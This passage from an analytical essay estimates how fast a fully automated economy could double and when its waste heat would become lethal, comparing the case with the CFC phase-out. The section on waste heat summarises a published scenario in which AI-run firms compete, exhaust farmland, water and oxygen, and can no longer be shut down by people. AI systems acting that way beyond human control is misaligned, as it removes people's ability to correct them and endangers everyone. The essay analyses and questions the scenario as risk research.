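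The industry was also unusually easy to regulate. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter. Spray cans could use cheap hydrocarbon propellants or a simple pump. Substitutes for refrigerants took longer to develop, but the same companies could expect to sell them, and nobody had to give up refrigeration. A harm that comes from all economic activity would be much harder to stop, because there would be far more producers to regulate and no obvious substitute.

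Governments also had time to spare because growth was slow. The next table shows how much an unchecked harm would grow during each stage of the response.

| Stage | Years | Growth, doubling every seven years | Growth, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the hole to treaty | 2 | 1.2-fold | 4-fold |
| Prediction to American spray-can ban | 4 | 1.5-fold | 16-fold |
| Prediction to treaty | 13 | 3.6-fold | about 8,000-fold |
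| Prediction to phase-out in industrial countries | 22 | 8.8-fold | about 4 million-fold |

The 13 years between the prediction and the treaty were about two doublings at the pace of CFCs, but would be 13 doublings for a harm that doubles every year. If scientists had predicted a harm when it stood at one percent of the lethal level, and it doubled every seven years, it would have been below 4 percent when governments signed the treaty. If it doubled every year, it would have become lethal about halfway through those 13 years. Scientists would have had to predict it at about one eight-thousandth of the lethal level to leave governments the full 13 years.

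Partial measures also gain less time when growth is fast. If a ban on spray cans halves releases and the remaining uses keep growing at the old rate, releases return to their previous level after one doubling time. That gives diplomats seven years if releases double every seven years, but only one year if releases double annually. The Montreal Protocol took more than 15 months after its adoption just to enter into force.

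## How fast a fully automated economy could double

CFC production doubled about every seven years, and the world economy now doubles about every 15. Both relied on human workers, whose numbers grow slowly. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that it usually takes factories only a few weeks to a few months to make as much equipment as they contain. But extra equipment is of little use without extra workers.

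According to Binder, this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and why most of their investment replaces worn-out equipment instead of adding to it. AI could change this if it learned to do all the mental work people do, because it could then also control robots. Operators have handled radioactive material by remote control since the 1940s, so machines under skilled control can already do skilled physical work. Once robots can build and run other robots, a factory owner who needs more workers can have them manufactured.

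### A toy economy of steel and machines

If machines do all the work, an economy can grow only as fast as its equipment can make more equipment. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the maximum rate. An economy with two industries, steelmaking and machine-building, is enough to show the method.

Suppose each machine contains 10 tonnes of steel. A steel mill needs one machine for every 20 tonnes it makes in a year, and a machine factory needs three machines for every four it builds in a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

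With 100 machines, this economy grows fastest if 40 are in steel mills and 60 in machine works. The mills make 800 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the 80 machines that the works can build. Ten of the 80 replace worn-out machines and the other 70 add to the stock, so it grows at a rate of 0.7 per year. New machines start work as soon as they are finished, so the stock doubles in ln 2 / 0.7 years, or just under one year.

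If each machine needed a human operator, and the number of operators grew by 1 percent a year, the economy could use only 1 percent more machines each year.

A poor starting mix also slows the first doubling. With 80 machines in the mills and 20 in the works, the works can build 27 machines a year, and much of the steel capacity stands idle. Even if every new machine goes to the works until the mix is right, the first doubling takes about 18 months. After that, each doubling takes a year.

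For a real economy, the same calculation uses input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to forecast American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. If an economy consumes nothing and every industry grows at the same rate g, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. For each unit of output, A gives the materials and services the industry uses up, D gives the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment it must hold. Only one value of g allows every industry to have positive output, and that value is von Neumann's maximum growth rate.

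### Binder's estimate for the United States

Binder applied this method to the US government's tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and found that a machine economy could double about once a year. The technical series behind the essay, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds costs and delays one at a time. The table gives doubling times in years, and each row includes everything in the rows above it.

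| What the calculation includes | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays in construction and installation | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Consumption of part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Robots make little difference because they are cheap compared with the work they do. A robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock at tasks worth $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computers would not affect growth significantly. But that increase would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years with factories running day and night, based on the technical series' own figures.

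Construction delays slow doubling less than one might expect. The table assumes an average delay of six months before materials for buildings become useful, and one month for equipment. If the delays were two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the doubling time would still be about 1.5 years before allowing for costlier mining.

Consumption has a larger effect. In the essay, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. This is faster than the last row of the table, probably because that row also includes delays and more expensive energy. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest more than half, because a rival that reinvested everything could have twice their production within two years.

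These figures are for an economy that has already shifted towards heavy industry. Machinery would make up 17 percent of output, up from 1 percent today, and construction 20 percent, up from 5. Similar calculations for 18 rich countries give comparable growth rates, so the result is not peculiar to American industry.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* drops the assumption that factories would still use the production methods of 2017, which engineers chose because wages were high and interest rates low. It does not allow for new inventions. Without human workers, firms could do without offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. They could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year.

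They could also bring back older methods. A 1947 steel mill employed more people than a modern one but needed much less machinery per tonne of steel, which is a good trade once labour is nearly free. Together these changes would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Binder is confident about the offices but much less confident about how much cheaper equipment could get.

### A slow start

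Today's economy is like the toy economy with too few machines in its machine works. It has plenty of housing, shops and consumer goods, but few machine tools and hardly any robots that can do general work.

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the change with 71 broader industries and keeps consumption at its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts small. Electricity output grows most slowly because power generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment to expand. It doubles in about four years and again in another two. Total production would also take several years to double.

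Rapid doubling requires little demolition. Allowing the model to scrap existing buildings and reuse their parts saves a few months at most, because people still need most of the buildings and a house contains little that would help to build a factory.

A slow start could mislead anyone who estimates warning time from recent growth. Suppose a harm rises in proportion to electricity use and stands at one percent of the lethal level when the build-up begins. An official who compounded correctly but assumed that every doubling would take four years, as the first did, would expect the harm to become lethal 27 years after the build-up began. If the second doubling took two years and later ones took 1.2 years each, the harm would become lethal in less than 12 years.

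### Robots that become cheaper to build

Binder's doubling time becomes constant because the technology stays the same. Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. They describe three stages, which would overlap in practice.

At first, AI would direct human workers. It could monitor workers through cameras and microphones, advise each one in real time and coordinate whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better work, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. The product is 12, which the two round down to ten.

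Robots would then replace the human workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. In 2022, American manufacturers produced goods worth about 48 percent of the value of their buildings and equipment, so they would need roughly two years to produce as much capital as they already had. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

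The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year, and would repay a cost of $100,000 in five months. But that cost assumes that existing factories build the robot. A rapidly growing robot industry would have to build new factories quickly, which lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human engineers and managers shortens it to about a year.

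The two methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on rough guesses about how much AI would raise productivity. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and its appendix ends with a looser estimate of "a few years".

Robot numbers have grown much more slowly so far. The number of robots of all kinds last took six years to double, and manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by May 2025. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation. Growing from 100,000 to 20 million in that time would take 7.6 doublings, or about one every six months. Binder compares the 20 million with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

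Davidson and Hadshar expect doubling times to shorten because goods usually become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. If robots cost half as much to build, the same factories can build twice as many, and the number of robots doubles in half the time. In most industries, production has to double between one and ten times before costs halve. For the whole economy it takes about three doublings, and Davidson and Hadshar use a range of one to five for robots.

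If costs halve after every three doublings, each doubling takes about 80 percent as long as the one before. Seven doublings then take

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁶ = 3.95

initial doubling times, compared with seven at a steady pace. The total depends heavily on how quickly costs fall:

| Doublings before costs halve | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Initial doubling times needed for seven doublings |
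|---|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 100 percent | 7.0 |
| 5 | 87 percent | 4.8 |
| 3 | 79 percent | 3.9 |
| 1 | 50 percent | 2.0 |

Suppose a harm is at one percent of the lethal level and will double over the next year. At a steady growth rate, it would become lethal in 6.6 years, but if each later doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before, it would become lethal in 3.9 years. A forecaster who correctly applied a steady exponential curve would therefore still overestimate the warning time, though by less than one who drew a straight line.

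If each doubling took a fifth less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into five times the length of the first, so some physical limit must end the acceleration. Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for the shortest realistic doubling time. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which shows that physical systems with brains can copy themselves that fast. In the final stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, very small machines would build almost anything at similar speeds.

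They also check whether robots could improve that much before reaching the largest number the Earth could support. If robots used 100 watts each, as a human body does, 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion of them, a billion times the 100,000 built so far. If costs fell tenfold for every thousandfold increase in production, doubling times would shrink from a year to a few hours by the time that many had been built.

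The calculation assumes that one cost trend continues over 30 doublings, and that mines, power stations and chip factories improve as fast as robots do. The comparison with fruit flies also favors fast doubling, since fruit flies find their food ready-made and produce only more fruit flies. Doubling in days or weeks is therefore much more speculative than doubling in a year.

### Estimates of a month or less

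In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Each transition made growth 60 to 250 times as fast. He writes that another transition like these would bring doubling times of a week to a month.

His arithmetic seems to be off, since 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. Two transitions are also not much evidence about a third, and the figures for prehistory are very uncertain. The article describes the earlier transitions as speculative and treats the pattern as a clue.

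His other argument, that factories can already reproduce their equipment in weeks or months, applies to some industries. Based on figures in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the machine-tool industry could make the machine tools it needs to double in about four weeks of production. An electricity industry based on today's solar panels would take about 19 months to generate the electricity it needs to double. Binder's whole economy takes about a year to double because machine shops cannot grow for long without more power.

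Better technology might remove this obstacle. Binder sketches a solar power system designed for fast copying, with thin plastic panels that last about a year, batteries made from iron ore, and 1,000 kilometres of transmission line. It would take about 10 days to generate the energy needed to build itself. If we include the factories that make its parts and the time they take to build, the system could double no faster than every 16 days. Other designs have minimum doubling times of 9 to 23 days.

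This limit applies only to energy. Robots, vehicles and computer chips need longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could hold the economy back more. The panels also depend on a type of solar cell that nobody has yet produced on a large scale.

### Tasks, adoption and materials

Many economists think that a few tasks that machines cannot do would hold back the whole economy. If a building firm had robots for every job except safety inspection, it could build only as fast as its inspectors could inspect. Jones and Tonetti build such "weak links" into a model based on about 70 years of American growth, and use it to simulate continued automation. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that they find AI raises output by only 4 percent by 2040, and that explosive growth might not be detectable until some time after 2100.

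Binder replies that people freed from other jobs could do the tasks that are not automated. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This assumes that almost anyone can learn those tasks, which is more plausible for inspection than for surgery. However, Binder's estimate covers only physical production, and building machines does not require surgery.

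A 20-fold increase is 4.3 doublings. A harm that started at one percent of the lethal level and grew in proportion to output would reach 20 percent before the shortage of people began to slow growth. Weak links might therefore prevent a catastrophe, but only if the last tasks still could not be automated after the machine economy had grown that much.

Another objection is that adoption may be slow, since electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity after they became widely available. Binder argues that slow adoption would delay rapid growth but not prevent it, and that generative AI has already spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. One speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* similarly says that the obstacles people expected have not appeared so far.

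However, this experience comes from software, which companies can adopt without building anything. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive growth, and as of July 2026 they gave no decisive evidence of a transformation in the economy as a whole. A delay before rapid growth starts would give governments more time to prepare, but it would not lengthen the warning time once a harm was detectable and doubling every year.

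Scarce minerals would probably not slow growth much, since mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output. Copper is the hardest case. An economy ten times as large would have to mine ore with about 0.15 percent copper, compared with 0.5 percent today, and would need about three times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, though the parts would be larger.

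Energy is a more serious problem. Building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would damage the climate catastrophically. A machine economy running day and night on solar power, with four hours of battery storage, would double in 1.5 years instead of 0.9, not counting construction delays. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. Two years is therefore a more realistic figure for current solar technology.

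Another reader suggested that advanced computer chips would be the bottleneck, because chip factories are complex and take a long time to build. Binder answered that chips make up a small share of the equipment an economy needs, so the economy could compensate by building more chip factories earlier. But Binder had not studied chips in detail and acknowledged that the tables might obscure the problem by counting chips as part of a larger industry.

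Governments could also forbid or restrict automation. Binder expects regulation to slow growth but not stop it, because any country that allowed robots would soon become much richer and better armed than its neighbours. This account of the incentives is plausible, but it omits the possibility of a treaty like the one that limited CFCs.

### Why economists expect much less growth

Most economists forecast much slower growth than a yearly doubling, partly because they often assume AI will stop improving. Cunningham (2025) complains that two prominent forecasts, of gains from AI of 0.06 percent and 1 percent a year, are simply extrapolations from what AI systems could already do. In a forecast by Korinek and Suh that assumes full automation, output triples in 15 years, which means it doubles in about nine and a half.

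But many economists still expect modest growth when they are told to assume great progress in AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists and skilled forecasters to imagine that by 2030 AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks and robots could work in any factory. In that case, the median economist forecast growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050, a rate at which the economy would double in 20 years. The economists' 80 percent ranges ran from 1 to 7 percent, and even at 7 percent the economy would take ten years to double.

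Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive. This finding undermines a claim in Binder's series that people who forecast slow growth are really forecasting that full automation will not happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute collected the economists' reasons for their answers in a summary also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Some noted that no developed country had ever sustained growth above 10 percent. Others wrote that power plants, data centres and robot factories take many years to build.

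Binder's calculation addresses the objection about construction times better than the one about the lack of a precedent. It includes construction times, and growth stays fast even when they are long. The lack of a precedent is harder to weigh, because no country has ever been able to manufacture its workers. It should still count against any model-based estimate, since a model can easily leave out an obstacle that nobody has met yet.

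The survey respondents were also forecasting something different from what Binder calculated. Their scenario described what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, so they could still expect regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing businesses to delay its use. They also forecast GDP, which counts goods at their prices. If machines became very cheap, their number could double several times while adding little to GDP. Side effects such as waste heat depend on how much the machines do, not on their price.

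Binder's analysis is best read as showing what full automation would make physically possible. Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood". The economists' forecasts are better evidence on likelihood, although they are opinions about a situation nobody has experienced.

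### Four doubling times

Four doubling times cover most of the range of these estimates for a machine economy past its slow start.

| Doubling time | What would have to be true | Time for a harm to grow from one percent to the lethal level |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | Today's methods, with solar power or with about half of output consumed | 13 years |
| One year | Today's methods, with nearly all output reinvested | 6.6 years |
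| Three months | Better methods and some new technology | 20 months |
| Two weeks | Technology close to the limits Binder calculates for solar power | 13 weeks |

The last column assumes that the harm grows in proportion to output and that the doubling time stays constant. Doubling times of one and two years have the best support, because they follow from measured flows between existing industries if machines can do all the work. A doubling time of three months is slightly shorter than Binder's estimate for known methods and matches the slow end of Hanson's historical pattern.

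A doubling time of two weeks is an extreme case. At that pace output would grow 67 million-fold in a year, so an economy could sustain it for only a few months.

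## Waste heat from a machine economy

An economy that doubled every year would soon affect air, water and land worldwide, even if nobody intended harm. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how this could kill people.

In Critch's story, companies adopt AI that manages a business better than people can, and those that refuse fall behind. Firms in materials, construction and utilities, already mostly automated, trade more and more with one another, and robots replace their last workers. Each firm tries to produce as much as possible in its own industry. Goods become very cheap, so people struggle to prove in court that anyone has harmed them, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries without them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms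 for basic needs and cannot shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, gradually run out.

Critch tells three versions of the story. AI replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, and in the third the banks keep up by automating themselves. All three end the same way because firms still compete to produce. Critch concludes that repairing or shutting down one AI system or one company might not prevent the outcome.

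The story does not explain why the firms would deplete the air's oxygen, when their owners also need to breathe and an AI that served them well would presumably try to prevent it. For the story to hold, the firms must also fail to agree on a limit, perhaps because each would gain by exceeding it while the others held back. The companies that made CFCs did not want to destroy ozone either, but they stopped only after governments set a limit for all of them.

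Critch gives no quantities or dates. Waste heat is a side effect of the same kind, and fairly simple physics is enough to estimate its lethal level. The illustrative calculation below assumes that energy use doubles as fast as output and that all of the heat stays on Earth.

### How much heat would be lethal

People use about 633 exajoules (billion billion joules) of energy a year, according to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026). That is an average of 20 terawatts (trillion watts), and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, the heat comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) derives the same figure from other statistics. Greenhouse gases and other human influences on the climate add about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much.

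*An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010) is a useful starting point for estimating how much warming would kill most people. A resting body has to get rid of the roughly 100 watts of heat it produces. Whether it can depends on temperature and humidity. The wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, combines the two. Human skin stays at 35 °C or below, so if the wet-bulb temperature rises above that, sweating no longer cools the body and a person can survive for only a few hours.

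Wet-bulb temperatures in Sherwood and Huber's data never exceeded 31 °C, and in most places the yearly peak was 26 or 27 °C. This peak would have to rise by about 8.5 degrees to reach 35 °C. In their climate model it rose by only 0.75 degrees for each degree of global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than the rest of the planet. Dividing 8.5 by 0.75 gives 11.3, and Sherwood and Huber conclude that warming of 11 to 12 °C would bring intolerable heat to the places where most people now live.

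Whether twelve degrees of warming would be lethal is debatable, since people could move or stay in air-conditioned buildings. Sherwood and Huber doubted that air conditioning would save most of humanity, partly because billions of people could not afford it. Air conditioning might be cheap in a machine economy, but it would not protect wild plants and animals, and power failures would be deadly.

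But their limit applies to someone who is naked, soaked with water, resting in the shade and standing in a gale. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* (2023) estimates that people's limits are 0.9 to 13.1 °C lower, with the largest differences for older women in dry heat. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* (2023) reports that later climate models also produced wet-bulb temperatures of 35 °C around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia after only 3 to 4 °C of global warming. Balbi and Lingam use 6 °C of warming as one of their thresholds because a study of how species depend on one another found that rapid warming of that size could cause biodiversity to collapse.

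The other input is how much extra heat the Earth sends into space when it warms. In *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the UN climate panel's 2021 report, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues estimate 1.16 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, with a range of 0.51 to 1.81. They expect the figure to fall as the planet warms, so a given amount of heat would then do more damage.

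At a rounded 1.2 watts per square metre per degree, 12 °C of warming takes 14.4 watts per square metre. Over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, that is about 7,300 terawatts. This is about 370 times what people use today, or 8.5 doublings. Other reasonable inputs change the number of terawatts a great deal but the number of doublings much less.

| Assumption | Lethal heat release, terawatts | Doublings from today |
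|---|---|---|
| 12 °C, 1.2 watts per degree | 7,300 | 8.5 |
| 12 °C, 0.51 watts per degree | 3,100 | 7.3 |
| 12 °C, 1.81 watts per degree | 11,100 | 9.1 |
| 6 °C, 1.2 watts per degree | 3,700 | 7.5 |

Energy use today is 0.27 percent of the lethal level and would reach one percent in less than two doublings. If it doubled every year, it would reach the lethal level in eight and a half years. Binder's slow start, in which electricity output takes about four years to double for the first time, would add several years.

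### Why thermometers would warn late

The planet takes time to warm because the ocean has to warm with it. According to Rahmstorf (1991), a fully mixed ocean would take about 150 years to respond to a change in heating, but a surface layer 100 metres deep would take only about five. Geoffroy, Saint-Martin and colleagues (2012) fitted a simple two-layer model to 12 detailed climate models in *Transient climate response in a two-box energy-balance model*. On average, the upper layer stored as much heat as an ocean surface layer 81 metres deep.

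A version with only the upper layer is enough to show the delay. Let H be the heat release in watts per square metre, w the warming so far in degrees, λ the extra heat that the Earth sends into space per degree, and C the heat that the surface layer stores per degree. Then

C × dw/dt = H − λ × w

If H holds steady, the warming eventually reaches H/λ. If H doubles every T years, w soon doubles at the same pace but stays behind. The share of the eventual warming that thermometers already show is

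1 / (1 + C × ln 2 / (λ × T))

A layer 70 metres deep stores about 6.7 watt-years per square metre for each degree of warming. With λ at 1.2 and heat release doubling every year, the measured warming is about 21 percent of what the current heat release will eventually cause. With the 81-metre depth that Geoffroy and colleagues found, the share is 18 percent. Heat sinking into the deep ocean would lower it slightly more.

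One percent of a lethal warming is 0.12 °C, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation. By the time thermometers showed that much warming, machines would already be releasing enough heat to eventually warm the planet by almost 0.6 °C, 4.9 percent of the lethal level. Only 4.4 doublings of heat output would remain before they released enough for a lethal warming, compared with 6.6 for a harm that people could measure without delay.

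The shorter the doubling time, the less a thermometer shows:

| Doubling time | Share of eventual warming already measured | Doublings left at 0.12 °C | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3 percent a year) | 86 percent | 6.4 | about 150 years |
| 2 years | 34 percent | 5.1 | 10 years |
| 1 year | 21 percent | 4.4 | 4.4 years |
| 3 months | 6 percent | 2.6 | 8 months |
| 2 weeks | 1 percent | 0 | none |

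The last row is very rough. Heat could not mix through 70 metres of water within a few weeks, so land and air would warm sooner than the formula implies.

With yearly doubling, the planet would have warmed by only about 2.5 °C when the heat release reached the lethal level. If the machines stopped multiplying but kept running, the warming would pass 6 °C within about three years and continue towards 12 °C. This further warming is committed harm only if the machines stay on. If people switched them off, the surface would start to cool almost at once and, in this simple model, lose half of the extra warmth in about four years. But in Critch's story, people can no longer switch the machines off.

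Measurements of the heat stored in the ocean and the rest of the climate system could provide an earlier warning, because stored heat varies less than surface temperature does. Forster and colleagues estimate that the Earth gained heat at a rate of 0.79 ± 0.27 watts per square metre from 2006 to 2018. Waste heat that doubled every year would add 0.27 watts per square metre, as much as the margin of error, when it reached about 2.4 percent of the lethal level. That is one doubling before thermometers showed 0.12 °C of warming. The extra warning time would probably be shorter, because the margin of error is for a 12-year average and a single year is harder to measure.

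Energy statistics would show the cause much sooner than either. Governments and companies already count the fuel and electricity they use, and nobody would overlook a year in which world energy use doubled. In one version of Critch's story, firms switch to digital currencies and auditors lose track of their dealings, but power stations would be harder to hide than those dealings. The statistics could reveal the growth at well under one percent of the lethal level, though someone would still have to recognise it as a harm.

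### Older estimates and slower growth

Scientists worried about waste heat long before anyone expected a machine economy. Balbi and Lingam quote the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko, who wrote in 1969 that at the growth rate of the time, in less than two hundred years people would produce heat comparable to the energy coming from the sun.

Balbi and Lingam ask how long a planet could stay habitable if a technological species, human or alien, kept increasing its energy use. In their model, a planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. To warm from 288 to 300 kelvin, a rise of 12 °C, the Earth would have to radiate (300/288)⁴ = 1.18 times as much heat as before. It absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, so waste heat would have to supply the extra 18 percent, or about 42 watts per square metre.

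This is about three times the 14.4 watts calculated above. Balbi and Lingam's figure is higher because they leave the atmosphere unchanged, which omits the extra heat trapped as warmer air holds more water vapour. They acknowledge that their model probably underestimates the warming. By their figure, the lethal level is 21,500 terawatts, which is 10.1 doublings away instead of 8.5.

Balbi and Lingam find that energy growth of about 1 percent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years of the start of industrial growth. The result hardly depends on how much heat the machines waste. If they gave off only a tenth as much heat for the same work, a species whose energy use grew by 2 percent a year would have a little over a century longer. Balbi and Lingam see three possible futures for such a species: it dies out, it stops increasing its energy use, or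 it moves the growth into space.

Nachtrieb and Smith apply the same physics to AI. They calculate that the Earth would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years if energy use grew by 15 percent a year, as AI's electricity use has done recently. Warming would reach a lethal 12 °C after about 40 years of such growth. But to get 67 years, they apply AI's growth rate to all energy use from the start, and AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024.

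The economist Wim Naudé estimates in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026) that waste heat could boil the oceans sooner, about 26 years after the invention of a superintelligence. That would take 13.6 doublings from the 18 terawatts he starts with, which implies an average doubling time of 1.9 years, close to the slower figures for a machine economy. People would die long before the oceans boiled. At the same pace, 12 °C of warming would be locked in after about 17 years.

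### The claim of a 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu (2026) give a much more alarming figure in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*. They propose treating AI's heat as a new "planetary boundary", a limit people must respect to keep the Earth stable, and write that accumulating heat will breach critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years.

Zhu and Zhu assume that the planet is 0.3 °C below a tipping point at 1.5 °C of warming and that each degree of warming takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so reaching the tipping point would take another 1.42 × 10²³ joules. They divide this by the 2.19 × 10²² joules that the Earth now gains each year and get 6.5 years.

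The arithmetic is right, but it has almost nothing to do with AI. The Earth is gaining heat mainly because greenhouse gases keep it from escaping. All the energy people use in a year, 6.3 × 10²⁰ joules, equals only 3 percent of that year's gain, and AI uses a small fraction of it. Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat "currently a minor factor" and describe the 6.5 years as what would happen without AI. If all human energy use were the only source of heat and none of it escaped into space, it would take more than 220 years to add the same amount of heat.

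They also warn that uncontrolled growth of AI could shorten the countdown to four or five years. AI would have to add about 3.3 × 10²² joules within five years to shorten it to five, over 50 times the energy people now use in a year. Even if all human energy use started doubling every year today, it would add only 2.5 × 10²² joules in five years. The shorter countdown would therefore require an industrial explosion that starts now and is even faster than Binder's.

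Their estimate of when greenhouse warming will reach 1.5 °C is also somewhat early, because they use a record rate of heat gain, 1.36 watts per square metre. At the 0.79 watts per square metre that Forster and colleagues give for 2006 to 2018, the same calculation gives 11 years. Warming of 1.5 °C may do serious and partly irreversible damage, but it is an eighth of the warming that Sherwood and Huber's work suggests would be lethal to most people.

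### Where 7,300 terawatts could come from

A machine economy can release a lethal amount of heat only if it can obtain that much energy. The 100 trillion robots that Davidson and Hadshar considered would use 10,000 terawatts, which is more than the lethal level. But they would run on sunlight, and using sunlight warms the planet much less than using the same amount of energy from fuel.

The ground turns most sunlight into heat anyway, so solar panels add only the heat from light that would otherwise go back into space. Balbi and Lingam put this extra heat at 30 percent of the power produced for ideal panels, which absorb all light and turn all of it into electricity. Zhu and Zhu go further in the first part of their series, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), and call solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe".

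Solar panels can add heat by absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected. They turn about a fifth of the light that hits them into electricity. If they reflect 5 percent of the light and cover bright desert that reflected 35 percent, they add 30 units of heat for every 20 units of electricity, more than a perfectly efficient fuel-burning plant would. On dark ground that reflected 10 percent, they would add only 5. How much solar power reduces waste heat therefore depends on how reflective the ground was.

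Land would be a tighter limit than heat. Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere averages 340 watts per square metre. Even if clouds and air blocked none of it, panels of this kind could supply 7,300 terawatts only by covering more than a fifth of the planet, an area equal to nearly three-quarters of all land. A solar-powered machine economy could take over the world's farmland well before it overheated the planet, and farmland is one of the resources that run out in Critch's story.

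Fuel in the ground could supply the energy for a short time. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium contain about 644,000 exajoules, 90 percent of it in coal. If energy use doubled every year, it would consume about half of this by the time it reached 7,300 terawatts, and the rest would sustain that level for another 16 months. But carbon dioxide would probably become lethal first. Sherwood and Huber calculate that burning all available fossil fuels could eventually warm the planet by 12 °C, even without waste heat, if climate sensitivity is at the high end of the usual range.

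Fusion could supply 7,300 terawatts for 68 million years from the deuterium in seawater, a heavy form of hydrogen, without releasing carbon dioxide. Researchers have got more energy out of a fusion reaction than they put into the fuel, but nobody has built a commercial fusion plant, and a machine economy would need millions of them. Solar panels in space would also avoid the limits of land and fuel, but all the power they beamed to Earth would become extra heat.

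Waste heat is most dangerous in a machine economy that has abundant fusion or space-based power but still does most of its work on Earth. An economy that relied on coal would probably ruin the climate first, and one that relied on solar panels would probably ruin the farmland first.

### Slower growth, orbit and cooling

Energy use may also stop doubling well before it reaches the lethal level. Nachtrieb and Smith expect rising electricity prices and more efficient computers to slow AI's growth, and say developers may run short of text to train on. Output could also grow faster than energy use. If each doubling of output took only 50 percent more energy, the economy could double 14 or 15 times, instead of 8.5, before it released a lethal amount of heat. But efficiency has limits, because melting steel and moving ore take a minimum amount of energy.

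Companies are already planning data centres in orbit, where they would not heat the Earth. In a vacuum, however, machines can lose heat only by radiating it. Zhu and Zhu estimate that cooling gigawatts of computers would take several square kilometres of radiators. A flat panel at room temperature radiates about 900 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so 7,300 terawatts would need 8 million square kilometres of panels, slightly more than the area of Australia. An economy with hundreds of times today's output could conceivably build them. But moving half of all machines into orbit would delay the heating on Earth by only one doubling time, and the rockets would release heat too.

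Machine owners would have only a weak reason to limit global warming, because hotter air makes computers and power stations work only slightly less well. A power station with steam at 527 °C can turn at most 62.5 percent of its heat into electricity when its surroundings are at 27 °C, and 61 percent when they are at 39 °C. Warming of 12 °C would kill most people, but it would reduce the station's maximum output by only about one-fortieth. Crowded industrial areas would overheat long before the planet did, but firms could solve that problem by spreading out, which would not reduce the total waste heat.

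## How much of the warning time institutions would have

Machine owners would have little reason of their own to limit waste heat, so governments would have to limit it before it became lethal. They could do so only if their response time were shorter than the warning time.
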